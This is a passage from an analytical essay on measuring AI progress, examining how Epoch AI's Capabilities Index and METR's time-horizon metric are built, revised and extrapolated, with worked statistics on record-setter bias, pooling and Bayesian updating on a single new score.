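2. A score is two steps away from capability. We have to get from the score to the skill the test measures, and from that skill to what we care about. Rough links are enough to rank models, but equal steps require both links to be almost exact.
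3. On the ECI, the size of a step comes from the curve that Epoch AI assumes.
4. On the time horizon, it comes from how long people take, which is not proportional to capability either.
5. The straight line of the ECI and the exponential curve of the time horizon are therefore the same picture in different units, and neither is the true shape of AI progress.

For the third step, Lewis considers the choice of the logistic curve a minor problem. The more serious problem is that the ECI needs every benchmark's curve to have the same basic shape. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles and science questions should rise with general capability in the same way. Without the assumption of a shared shape, the scores only rank the models.

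For the fourth step, Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 293 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which has one of 719 minutes. If minutes were units of capability, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks the trend is exponential because of how long people take on the tasks. When a problem gets somewhat harder, the time a person needs may multiply, so a model that improves steadily will handle tasks of exponentially increasing length.

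An earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, disagrees with Lewis on this point. It also rejects slopes and trend lines for most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, for example, a 20-point jump could mean that a model has become much better at mathematics or has learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. But it considers the time horizon a more natural unit, because hours of work are a real quantity. Lewis's comparison shows that even a real quantity like this can be a poor measure of capability.

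### Whether the 2024 speed-up is an artefact

The argument about units is weaker against claims about sudden bends. A smooth change of units can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but not into two straight lines that meet at a corner. Both the ECI and the time horizon seem to have such a corner in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These corners could be artefacts only if both scales have a corner of their own at the level models had reached by then, which Lewis suggests they do.

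The number of benchmarks in the ECI grew rapidly from 2024, and most of the new ones tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where we would expect reasoning models to do best. If the mix of tests shifted towards these models' strengths, their measured capability would rise faster than their general capability. Lewis finds that the slopes of benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, which may be a sign of this.

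The time horizon combines two sets of tasks. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions that take seconds, and most of the others are longer software tasks. A long task is roughly a chain of short ones, so a model that raises its success rate on single steps from 90% to 95% raises its chance of completing 20 in a row from 12% to 36%. Steady progress could therefore look faster once models move from the short tasks to the long ones, and Lewis finds that METR's raw scores start to rise faster at about that point. On this account, the two measures agree about 2024 because they share a flaw, in that both began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models.

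The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, and Lewis calls it far from conclusive. Recent benchmarks may be better at separating models, in which case the formula already allows for their steeper slopes. Old benchmarks may also have shallow estimated slopes because recent models score near the top of them. For the time horizon, some evidence points against a large effect. In March 2026 METR left out the short tasks, and its estimates changed by less than 10%, or about a seventh of a doubling. An error of that size is far too small to produce the speed-up among recent models. This test is weak evidence about the earliest models, though, because their time horizons depend almost entirely on the short tasks.

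### What a forecast needs from its units

A common reply to the argument about units is that, as with the next ECI record, a forecast of a stated threshold, such as a time horizon of 16 hours by a certain date, can be checked even if the measure's steps are unequal. Lewis agrees, but points out that someone still has to explain why 16 hours matters. Choosing the threshold now involves the difficult task of linking the measure to the real world. A reader who runs a panel that estimates how close AI is to a defined threshold made the same concession in reply to the essay.

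The reply is right about checking forecasts, but the choice of units affects the forecasts themselves because it changes which line we extend. Suppose the time horizons in four successive years are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. A straight line on a log scale reaches 16 hours one year later, while a straight line fitted to the hours themselves takes almost four years to get there. We choose the log scale for a good practical reason, which is that the past series was straight on it. A forecaster can test that choice by checking whether its predictions come true, without deciding what capability is.

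Lewis prefers economic measures such as revenue, which at least have a clear meaning. But extrapolating them can also be misleading. One reader observed that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its trend, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

### Changes to the test

A series can also bend because the evaluators have changed how they measure it. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to different software. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

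When METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models on new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means about 26% more doublings a year. The models themselves had not changed, but the estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones. The time horizon of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. This increased the number of doublings between the two models from 4.0 to 5.9.

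METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. The new doubling time is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks were the same, so the shift is larger than the interval makes it seem.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The update changed the recent part of the series, which forecasters rely on most.

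GPT-5's new estimate is 55% higher than its old one, a difference equal to more than three months of progress on the old trend. A forecaster who missed the update could easily have seen an acceleration that wasn't there.

The choice of statistical method matters too, especially for the best models. Few of METR's tasks are hard enough to challenge them, so the assumed curve has more influence on their estimates. METR found one mistake, a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR then tried other reasonable methods. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with each change converted into days of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

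| Analysis | 50% time horizon | Days of progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min | |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h | about 55 |
| Same curve slope for all models | a little over 8 h | about 70 |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | about 85 |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 h 11 min | about 95 |
| Public tasks left out and task lengths adjusted | 5 h 20 min | about 155 |

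Oddly, giving the model extra successes lowers its time horizon in the second row. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. When a model does fail a few, the fitted curve is shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter one.

The method in the third row, which uses the same slope for every model, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, so there is a good case for making it the standard. The adjustment for errors in task lengths is much less certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length, and it can't rule out any correction from zero to 60% for top models. Leaving out the public tasks changed most other models' time horizons by only 5 to 10%. METR suspects that the larger change for Claude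 Opus 4.6 comes from a handful of tasks on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, which might otherwise have explained the change.

METR notes that these results are inside the model's very wide confidence interval, and that the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. But most of the changes lower recent time horizons, and several affect older models less. If these changes are right, recent growth has been somewhat slower than in the published series.

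Even an unchanged test can give a misleading trend if later models get more resources. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* cites a puzzle benchmark on which GPT-5.4 scored highest at $8.08 per attempt, while a lower-scoring setting of GPT-5.1 cost $0.28. Part of the rise in scores may have come from spending more.

### Telling an artefact from a real change

To find out whether a ceiling is causing an apparent slowdown, we can compare the same two models on easier and harder tests. A ceiling reduces gains only where scores are already high, but a real slowdown should reduce them everywhere. Anthropic reports results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out less than three months apart. (Some of the scores are for the Mythos versions, which have looser safeguards.)

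| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80% | 81.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 24.7% | 52.6% |

The last two rows show large gains, although progress would seem to have stopped if we looked only at the first two. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose by only three points from the middle of the range, so ceilings may not explain all the differences. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, and a new one may happen to suit their latest model.

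Comparing results at the same cost also helps. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 2.9 points higher than Claude Fable 5, but for a little over half the price. A chart of top scores would leave out most of that improvement.

The forum writer who predicted the SWE-bench Verified plateau suggested another check. If task difficulty follows a bell curve and progress is steady, the rise from 50% to 88% should take as long as the rise from 12% to 50%. If the second rise takes longer, that suggests a slowdown. Faulty questions also lengthen the second rise, so the check needs several benchmarks whose faults are unlikely to be similar.

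When evaluators revise a test, forecasters should compare new models only with old models scored on the revised version. If the bend appears on both versions, the revision did not cause it. Epoch AI could refit the ECI using only benchmarks released before 2024. If the speed-up remained, the new benchmarks could not have caused it. If it disappeared, we would learn less, because the smaller set of scores might be too noisy to show a real speed-up.

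The timing of a bend in different groups of models also helps identify its cause. If the scale has a corner at a certain level, a company a year behind the frontier should show the same speed-up a year later, when its models reach that level. If reasoning training caused the speed-up, the company's models should improve faster once it adopts that training, whatever level they have reached.

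## Building one series from many models

A model's score can differ from the trend line for two reasons. The first is measurement error, the difference between the model's score and its true ability, which arises because each model has taken only a limited number of tests. The second is scatter, the difference between the model's true ability and the line. Scatter would remain even with perfect tests, because companies release models at irregular intervals and some training runs turn out better than others.

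If the two are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

variance of residuals = variance of scatter + variance of measurement error

Suppose a single benchmark measures a model's ability with a standard error of 3 points, and true abilities scatter around the line by 1.5 points. If errors on different benchmarks are independent, running more of them has this effect:

| Benchmarks per model | Measurement error | Scatter | Typical residual |
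|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 36 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The typical residual stays above 1.5 points no matter how many benchmarks we add. With more benchmarks we can measure each model's position more precisely, but this doesn't reduce how much the models themselves vary around the trend line.

Measurement error also shrinks more slowly than the table shows, because benchmarks overlap. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Most of that correlation exists because better models do better at nearly everything. But the gap between the two figures suggests that tests in the same category also share something more specific, so a second coding test partly repeats the error of the first.

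In the real ECI, the two sources of error are hard to separate. The 13 records in Epoch AI's September data have residuals with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is smaller than the typical measurement error of about 1.5 points that the published intervals imply. Residuals include measurement error, so at first glance their spread should be larger.

This is probably because the models share much of their error. If the scale is slightly too stretched above GPT-5, every later model scores too high, and the line gets steeper without any model moving away from it. The intervals fit this explanation, since the error they imply grows from about 1.1 points for GPT-5 Pro, which is close to an anchor model, to almost 2 for Claude Fable 5. So a forecaster can't find the true scatter by subtracting the published errors from the residuals.

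### Weighting and pooling

Scores with smaller errors should get more weight. In *A benchmark is a sensor*, the error is about 0.75 ECI points for a mid-range score and 4 for one near the ceiling. If a model's mid-range result implies an ECI of 160 and its near-ceiling result implies 168, the plain average is 164, with an error of about 2 points. That is a larger error than the mid-range result has alone.

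Inverse-variance weighting avoids this by giving each result a weight of one over its squared error. The weights here are 1.78 and 0.06, so the average is 160.3, with an error slightly below 0.75. Fitting the ECI has a similar effect, and Epoch AI says the index gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks.

For a trend line, the weights should include scatter as well:

weight of a model = 1 / (scatter² + measurement error²)

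Leaving out scatter would give GPT-5 infinite weight, because as an anchor model it has no measurement error, and would absurdly force the line to pass through it. Including scatter also makes the weights more equal. A model with an error of 1 point gets four times the weight of a model with an error of 2 points if we ignore scatter, but only about twice the weight if scatter is 1.5 points. Epoch AI gives every model the same weight, which is reasonable if scatter is large compared with the errors.

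Pooling means using what we know about other models to improve the estimate for one. Suppose three laboratories each release a model in the same month:

| Laboratory | Score | Measurement error | Weight if all are equally able | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 1.0 | 64% | 160.5 |
| B | 163 | 1.5 | 29% | 162.9 |
| C | 169 | 3.0 | 7% | 164.6 |

If we assume that all three models are equally able, we should pool their scores completely and estimate their shared ability as the weighted average, 161.5. If we assume that they have nothing in common, we keep the scores as they are, and C leads A by nine points.

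Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each score part of the way toward a common mean. Suppose the true abilities of different laboratories' models vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 2 points. When the weights include this variation, the mean is 162.7. The fraction each score moves is its error variance divided by the sum of its error variance and the variance between laboratories. For C, this is 9 / (9 + 4), or 69%, so its estimate drops from 169 to 164.6. A's score is more precise, so it moves only 20% of the way. C's lead over A shrinks from nine points to about four.

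When each laboratory has several models, the same method can estimate a lasting offset for each laboratory. "Claudiness" is partly such an offset. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found that its coding side has lasted across most generations of Claude models, so adding several coding benchmarks to the index could raise the scores of many Anthropic models at once.

Neither of the main measures pools information about models from the same developer. METR fits each model separately, and Epoch AI pools information only about benchmarks.

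*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, pools scores from many models to estimate four separate skills for each one. Its table of scores is only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. To make up for the missing data, it assumes that each release in a model family probably improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. It also ties versions with different thinking times to the same base release. These assumptions, together with an assumed ranking of human test-takers, improved the index's predictions of scores left out of the fit.

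Assuming that newer models are better is useful for describing models but risky for testing a trend. If a new model scores below expectations, the assumption raises its estimate. The effect is strongest just after release, when the model has few scores and people most want to know whether progress has slowed. A forecaster testing for a slowdown should prefer estimates that ignore release dates, or that pool only across laboratories and benchmarks.

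### Why record-setters look better than they are

A frontier series keeps the highest scores, which are more likely than others to include lucky errors. Suppose five models are equally able and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the five scores overstates ability by about 1.7 points on average, because the expected maximum of five such errors is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The bias is about 0.8 points with two models and about 2.3 with ten.

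Even if progress stopped, the frontier would therefore seem to rise slowly for a while. If companies released those five models one after another, about 2.3 of them would set records on average, counting the first. The record would rise by 1.7 points, as much as in more than six weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

Shared errors reduce the bias, because an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect which model comes first. If the five errors had a correlation of 0.8, the bias would be about 0.8 points.

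Such clusters occur in Epoch AI's September data, where GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all score between 161.1 and 162.5, each with a measurement error of nearly 2 points. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

When models have close scores, a refit can change which of them count as records. In the data that Epoch AI used to compare how long models had led the index, Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, so it is not a record. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 counts as a record because it scores 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7.

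If the number of close competitors and the size of their errors stay the same, the bias raises every record by the same amount and leaves the slope correct. The bias changes the slope if competition gets closer or measurement gets noisier.

Competition has become closer. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. If the bias grew from zero to 1.7 points over three years, it would add about 0.6 points a year to the slope, far too little to explain a rise from 6 points a year to 14. Over six months, the same increase would add more than 3 points a year, enough to look like a real acceleration.

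The bias also can't explain every high score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about six points above the September trend line for its release date. The comparison is rough because the statistical method changed in between, but the model would still be well above the line after subtracting 1.7 points.

The simplest remedy is to test the record-holder again on benchmarks that weren't used to choose it, so that its luck on the old tests doesn't affect the new scores. Partial pooling also helps, because it pulls extreme scores toward the rest.

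*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead finds the record separately in each draw from the posterior. This accounts for uncertainty about which model is best, but it removes the bias only if the priors shrink extreme scores by the right amount. With flat priors, each draw adds fresh noise to scores that are already noisy, and the bias in the five-model example rises from 1.7 points to about 2.5.

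### Four ways of choosing the points

Using only the models that set a record on release is one of several ways to build a series. When Epoch AI compared rival curves in April 2026, it prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions with each.

| Rule | Points in the series | What it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Every model that beat all earlier ones | Small or cheap models dragging down the line | Favours lucky scores |
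| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Choosing models because they scored well | Depends on what companies call their models |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | Busy months counting for more than quiet ones | More frequent releases can look like faster progress |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line between one record and the next, read off each day | Changes in the frequency of releases | Hides pauses between records |

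The daily maximum can rise faster simply because companies release models more often. Suppose the best achievable ability rises steadily by 12 points a year and companies release a record-setting model every six months. The daily maximum stays flat for six months and then jumps by 6 points, so on average it is 3 points behind the steady rise. If companies switch to monthly releases, the jumps shrink to 1 point and the average lag to half a point. The switch adds 2.5 points to the series, although the technology is improving no faster.

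Interpolation removes the lag by spreading each gain over the days before it. But we can't fill in the days since the latest record until the next one arrives. Interpolation also turns a year of standstill followed by a large jump into a year of steady progress, so it is a poor way to spot a stall as it happens.

Both daily rules produce hundreds of points a year from a handful of models, so most of the points add no new measurements. A standard regression that treated them all as independent would give error bars that are much too narrow.

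### Models are not independent evidence

Records on release have a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI models set ten of the 13 records behind the 14-points-a-year line, and some of those models are closely related. For example, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that use more computing power. If OpenAI's training went unusually well or badly for a year, several of the scores would rise or fall together.

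A simple formula shows how much this matters. If n results all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is as precise as that of this many independent results:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which score 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2 in Epoch AI's data. If the errors in these scores have a correlation of 0.8, the three together carry about as much information as 1.2 independent scores. Updating on each one as if it were independent would count nearly the same evidence three times.

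Models from different companies are also related. Researchers move between companies and copy successful methods, so the switch to reasoning models lifted several companies' scores within months. A new generation of chips can also lift several companies' scores together, because they get access to it at around the same time. The resulting progress is real, but a run of good results is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because five strong models may all reflect one improvement that won't happen again.

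Different companies' models also take the same tests, so faults in the tests affect all their results. METR's January 2026 revision changed the estimates for many models at once, even though the models were the same. The software used to run the tests also affects the results. When METR compared its old and new systems on the same tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old one. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes on the old system and 6.0 minutes on the new one.

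METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the time-horizon intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task, and recalculates the time horizon. Sampling whole families accounts for the fact that a model good at one task will probably be good at its close variants. But METR does this separately for each model, so the intervals don't show how much two models' errors move together when both face the same unusually hard tasks. To find out which model is ahead, we should draw the same tasks for both and compare their time horizons in each round.

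### METR's long tasks and the charge of gaming

Shared tests are especially worrying when there are few of them. One critic of METR's 2025 estimates pointed out that frontier models had time horizons of about one to four hours that year, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range.

The range from one hour to four hours spans two doublings, so if the 14 tasks are evenly spaced on a log scale, there are seven per doubling. Solving one more task then raises the time horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, which is about a month of apparent progress at one doubling every seven months.

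A few tasks can also pull an estimate down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated 50% time horizon was just under an hour because it solved none of the six tasks lasting two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model for such work on safety grounds.

The critic's more serious charge was that companies could inflate their results, even by accident. The task descriptions were public, and many of the longer tasks involved cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering, which companies were already trying to improve. A company could train on similar problems and raise its time horizon without making its models much better at other long tasks.

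The evidence for gaming is weak. Leaving out METR's public tasks made little difference to most models' time horizons. That test can detect memorised answers, but it would miss training on similar private problems, which should improve results on the private tasks too. The measured gain would then be real for that kind of work but misleading about other kinds. Newer estimates use more long tasks, so luck on any one matters less. METR reports that with the larger task set, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But adding more tasks of the same kind would not correct for training aimed at that kind of task.

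Like record-setter bias, gaming makes progress look faster only if it has increased over time. A constant boost to every model raises the level but leaves the doubling time unchanged. The ECI has the same weakness, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and publish only their best scores. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which helps with selective reporting but helps less with training aimed at the tests.

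The critic also argued that METR's method makes an exponential trend almost inevitable. Using only each model's overall success rate and one fixed curve slope, the critic recovered nearly the same trend. This suggests that time horizons contain little information beyond accuracy on METR's mix of tasks. But the method doesn't guarantee an exponential trend, because it doesn't determine when a model will solve the next task. If the next success had come two years later, the trend line would have bent. A METR employee replied that many other curves would give the same exponential growth, so the choice of a logistic curve doesn't explain it.

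### GPT-4.5 and the choice of comparison group

All these choices assume that we know which models belong in the same series. GPT-4.5 shows what can happen when we don't. OpenAI released this large model, which had no reasoning training, on 27 February 2025, when reasoning models already led the index. It scores 137.6 in Epoch AI's September data, with a 90% interval from 134.9 to 139.4.

| Comparison group | Trend line on release date | 90% prediction interval | GPT-4.5's residual |
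|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models | 135.6 | 130.3 to 140.4 | +2.1 |
| Reasoning models | 143.8 | 140.8 to 147.0 | −6.2 |

GPT-4.5 was about four months ahead of the non-reasoning trend and about five months behind the reasoning trend, with each gap converted to months at that group's own rate of progress. Measurement error can't explain the gap between GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models, because even the top of GPT-4.5's interval is below the bottom of their range.

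The positive residual is also slightly too small. GPT-4.5 is the last of the ten points used to fit the non-reasoning line, so it pulls the end of the line toward itself. Without GPT-4.5, the line would be at about 134.9 and the residual would be about 2.7.

Which trend line to compare GPT-4.5 with depends on the question. The non-reasoning line is the right one for judging whether models without reasoning training were still improving at their old pace, and GPT-4.5 is evidence that they were. GPT-4.5 hardly matters to the question of what the best available model could do, because it didn't beat the 142.7 that o1 had scored two months earlier. But a series of named releases would probably include it, and a forecaster who compared it with the reasoning line could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed, when GPT-4.5 was just a different kind of model.

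The boundary between the groups is partly a convention. Epoch AI counts every model up to and including GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven listed exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. This puts GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 without reasoning training, in the reasoning group, where it is eight points below the line. The fit is unaffected only because GPT-4.1 wasn't a record. Epoch AI also notes that the split isn't clean, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at around the same time. Forecasters should therefore classify a model before they see its score. Otherwise, they can make a result like GPT-4.5's support either conclusion.

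## How far one new result should move a forecaster

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the ECI. Epoch AI's trend line, which used data from 1 September, was at about 167.9 on the release date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.4 to 173.9. The score was about six points above the line and just outside the interval. Mantell and Stewart noted that AI's own contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but cautioned that the score was "just one data point". Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much one data point should change a forecast.

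### How Epoch AI builds the interval

Epoch AI starts from 500 bootstrap samples of the index. A bootstrap resamples the data at random to show how much an estimate could have varied, so each sample gives every model a slightly different ECI. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the frontier series in each sample, producing 500 intercepts (a), 500 slopes (b) and 500 estimates of how far models typically fall from the line (s).

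The next step allows for that scatter. Since s comes from only about 13 records, Epoch AI uses Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. Averaging over the samples gives the probability that the next record, on date t, will be no higher than x:

P(score ≤ x) = average of F((x − a − b × t) / s) over the 500 samples

Here F is the cumulative t-distribution. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the result.

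The interval extends further above the line (6 points on 9 November) than below it (3.5 points), probably because the resampled scales stretch further above GPT-5 than they shrink. It also widens with time, from 6.1 points at GPT-5's release to 9.5 points in November 2026. If models scatter around the line as much as before, that scatter accounts for only about 40% of the variance by then, and differences among the 500 lines account for the other 60%.

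The formula leaves out error in the slope of the fitted line. Even if the index were measured perfectly, a line through 13 scattered records could be a little too steep or too flat. Including this error would widen the November interval by less than 10%.

### Three hypotheses

A Bayes factor compares how probable a score of 174 was under rival accounts of progress. In one account, the frontier is still rising by 14 points a year. In the other two, that pace either doubled or halved on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The trend line rises by 2.6 points between that date and 9 November. Doubling the pace adds another 2.6 points to the expected score, and halving it subtracts 1.3.

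We also need a standard deviation. No single bell curve matches a lopsided interval, but two approximations are reasonable. The distance from the line to the top of the interval implies a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and the interval's full width implies 2.9. The likelihoods below are the heights of the bell curves at 174, which are roughly the probabilities of a score within half a point of 174.

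| Hypothesis | Expected score | Distance from 174 | Likelihood (SD 3.7) | Likelihood (SD 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace continues | 167.9 | 6.1 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| Pace doubled | 170.5 | 3.5 | 0.069 | 0.066 |
| Pace halved | 166.6 | 7.4 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The Bayes factor for doubling over continuation is 2.5 with the wider spread and 4.4 with the narrower one. For halving over continuation, it is 0.53 with the wider spread and 0.35 with the narrower one. If we centre the narrower curve on the middle of the interval instead of on the trend line, the factor for doubling falls to about 3.

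The score was higher than any of the three hypotheses predicted, and it favours doubling only because doubling's prediction was the closest. Even a hypothesis that predicted exactly 174 would be favoured over continuation by this one result by only 3.9 to 1 with the wider spread, or 9.1 to 1 with the narrower one.

### From prior to posterior

A forecaster who gives continuation 80% and the other two hypotheses 10% each would multiply these by 1, 2.5 and 0.53, which gives 80, 25 and 5.3. Dividing 25 by the total of 110.3 gives a 23% probability that the pace has doubled. Other starting points give different answers:

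| Prior (continues / doubled / halved) | Probability of doubling, factor of 2.5 | Probability of doubling, factor of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 12% | 19% |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 23% | 35% |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | 64% | 77% |

The prior matters more here than the spread. For the forecaster in the middle row, the expected pace rises from just under 15 points a year to between 17 and 19, which is a real change but much smaller than switching to a forecast of 28.

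In April 2026, Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave about a 73% chance of a score of at least 170 by the end of the year, with a median of around 174. Reaching 174 from GPT-5.4 Pro's score in March would take about 19 points a year, so someone who agreed with the market already expected a faster pace than Epoch AI's line.

### Whether the line and the score share a scale

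This calculation assumes that an ECI of 174 meant the same thing in November as it would have in September. The change in GPT-6 Astra's reported score is a reason to doubt that. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave it 166, but by 11 November Mantell and Stewart were reporting 169. That change moves the model from less than a point above the September trend line for its release date to almost four points above it.

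Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian method in early November moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Some scores had also risen before the switch, such as Claude Fable 5.1's, which went from 164 to 166 by October. New test results, rather than the switch, may explain much of the change in scores, since Epoch AI notes that they can shift the ECI of other models too.

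If the whole top of the scale has risen, the trend line should rise with it. This makes a large difference to the Bayes factor for doubling:

| Rise in the scale | Adjusted trend line | Claude Fable 5.2's residual | Factor (SD 3.7) | Factor (SD 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167.9 | +6.1 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 point | 168.9 | +5.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 3 points | 170.9 | +3.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The proper solution is to refit the trend to the revised scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists no such refit among its publications from 30 October to 18 November. Adding GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 to the 13 older records raises the slope from 14 points a year to about 16, but this mixes the two scales.

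A forecaster can avoid mixing them by comparing only the two November figures. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra after 67 days. The expected gain was 2.6 points if the pace continued and 5.2 if it doubled. The actual gain is close to the 5.2 expected from doubling, but both models' scores scatter around the trend line, which gives their difference a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The Bayes factor in favor of doubling is therefore only about 1.5. This comparison also ignores any speed-up that had already raised GPT-6 Astra's score.

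A change of scale can be misleading, as happened with a rival index. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* pointed out that these scores came from an outdated version of the index and that the two models tied at 53 on the current version. By November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was level with a model that scored 57.

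GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor, scored five points higher, which implies a score of about 62. Someone who compared that with the 61 from September would think OpenAI had made almost no progress. Manifold's market has a sensible rule for such cases. It uses the latest official scores, but the person who settles the market may adjust them if their meaning has changed.

### Choosing hypotheses after the result

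The example above tests a doubling because the score was high. If Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 162, a slowdown would have seemed the natural hypothesis. One way to correct for choosing the hypothesis after seeing the score is to test whether the pace changed at all, treating doubling and halving as equally likely. The Bayes factor for a change is then the average of the factors for doubling and halving, which is 1.5 with the wider spread and 2.4 with the narrower one.

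Dating the doubling to 3 September is also convenient. If the pace had doubled when Claude Fable 5 came out in June, the expected score by 3 September would have been 168.6, well above the 166 that Lee reported for GPT-6 Astra. If it had doubled in late October, it would have come too late to matter. A forecaster who thought there was a 10% chance of a doubling sometime in 2026 should have given a much lower probability to one in early September.

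The choice of break date can also change the apparent size of a speed-up. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it compared the slopes before and after a chosen model. According to notes on that assessment, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the later slope was 1.86 times the earlier one with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times with the break at Claude Opus 4.6.

In this case, though, people were discussing a doubling before the score came out. A Globaia summary describes METR's 5 November assessment of whether AI research at Anthropic was accelerating. Two days later, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators thought the company's pace had doubled. So the hypothesis was not formed purely in hindsight, and a forecaster could reasonably have raised its prior probability.

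But METR's evidence and Claude Fable 5.2's score may overlap. Globaia notes that METR's benchmark trend included unreleased Anthropic models, and Claude Fable 5.2, then four days from release, could have been one of them. A forecaster who raised the prior because of METR's assessment and then applied the full Bayes factor might have counted the same model twice. The assessment also relied partly on a subjective estimate and covered only one company, while Epoch AI's line describes the whole frontier.

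### Heavy tails and saturated tests

The normal distribution is an assumption, and real scores may have heavier tails, meaning that results far from the line are more common than it implies. To see how much this matters, we can use a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails, and keep the 90% interval the same width. For a score of 174, the Bayes factor for doubling changes only slightly, from 4.4 to 4.1 with the narrower interval and from 2.5 to 3.1 with the wider one.

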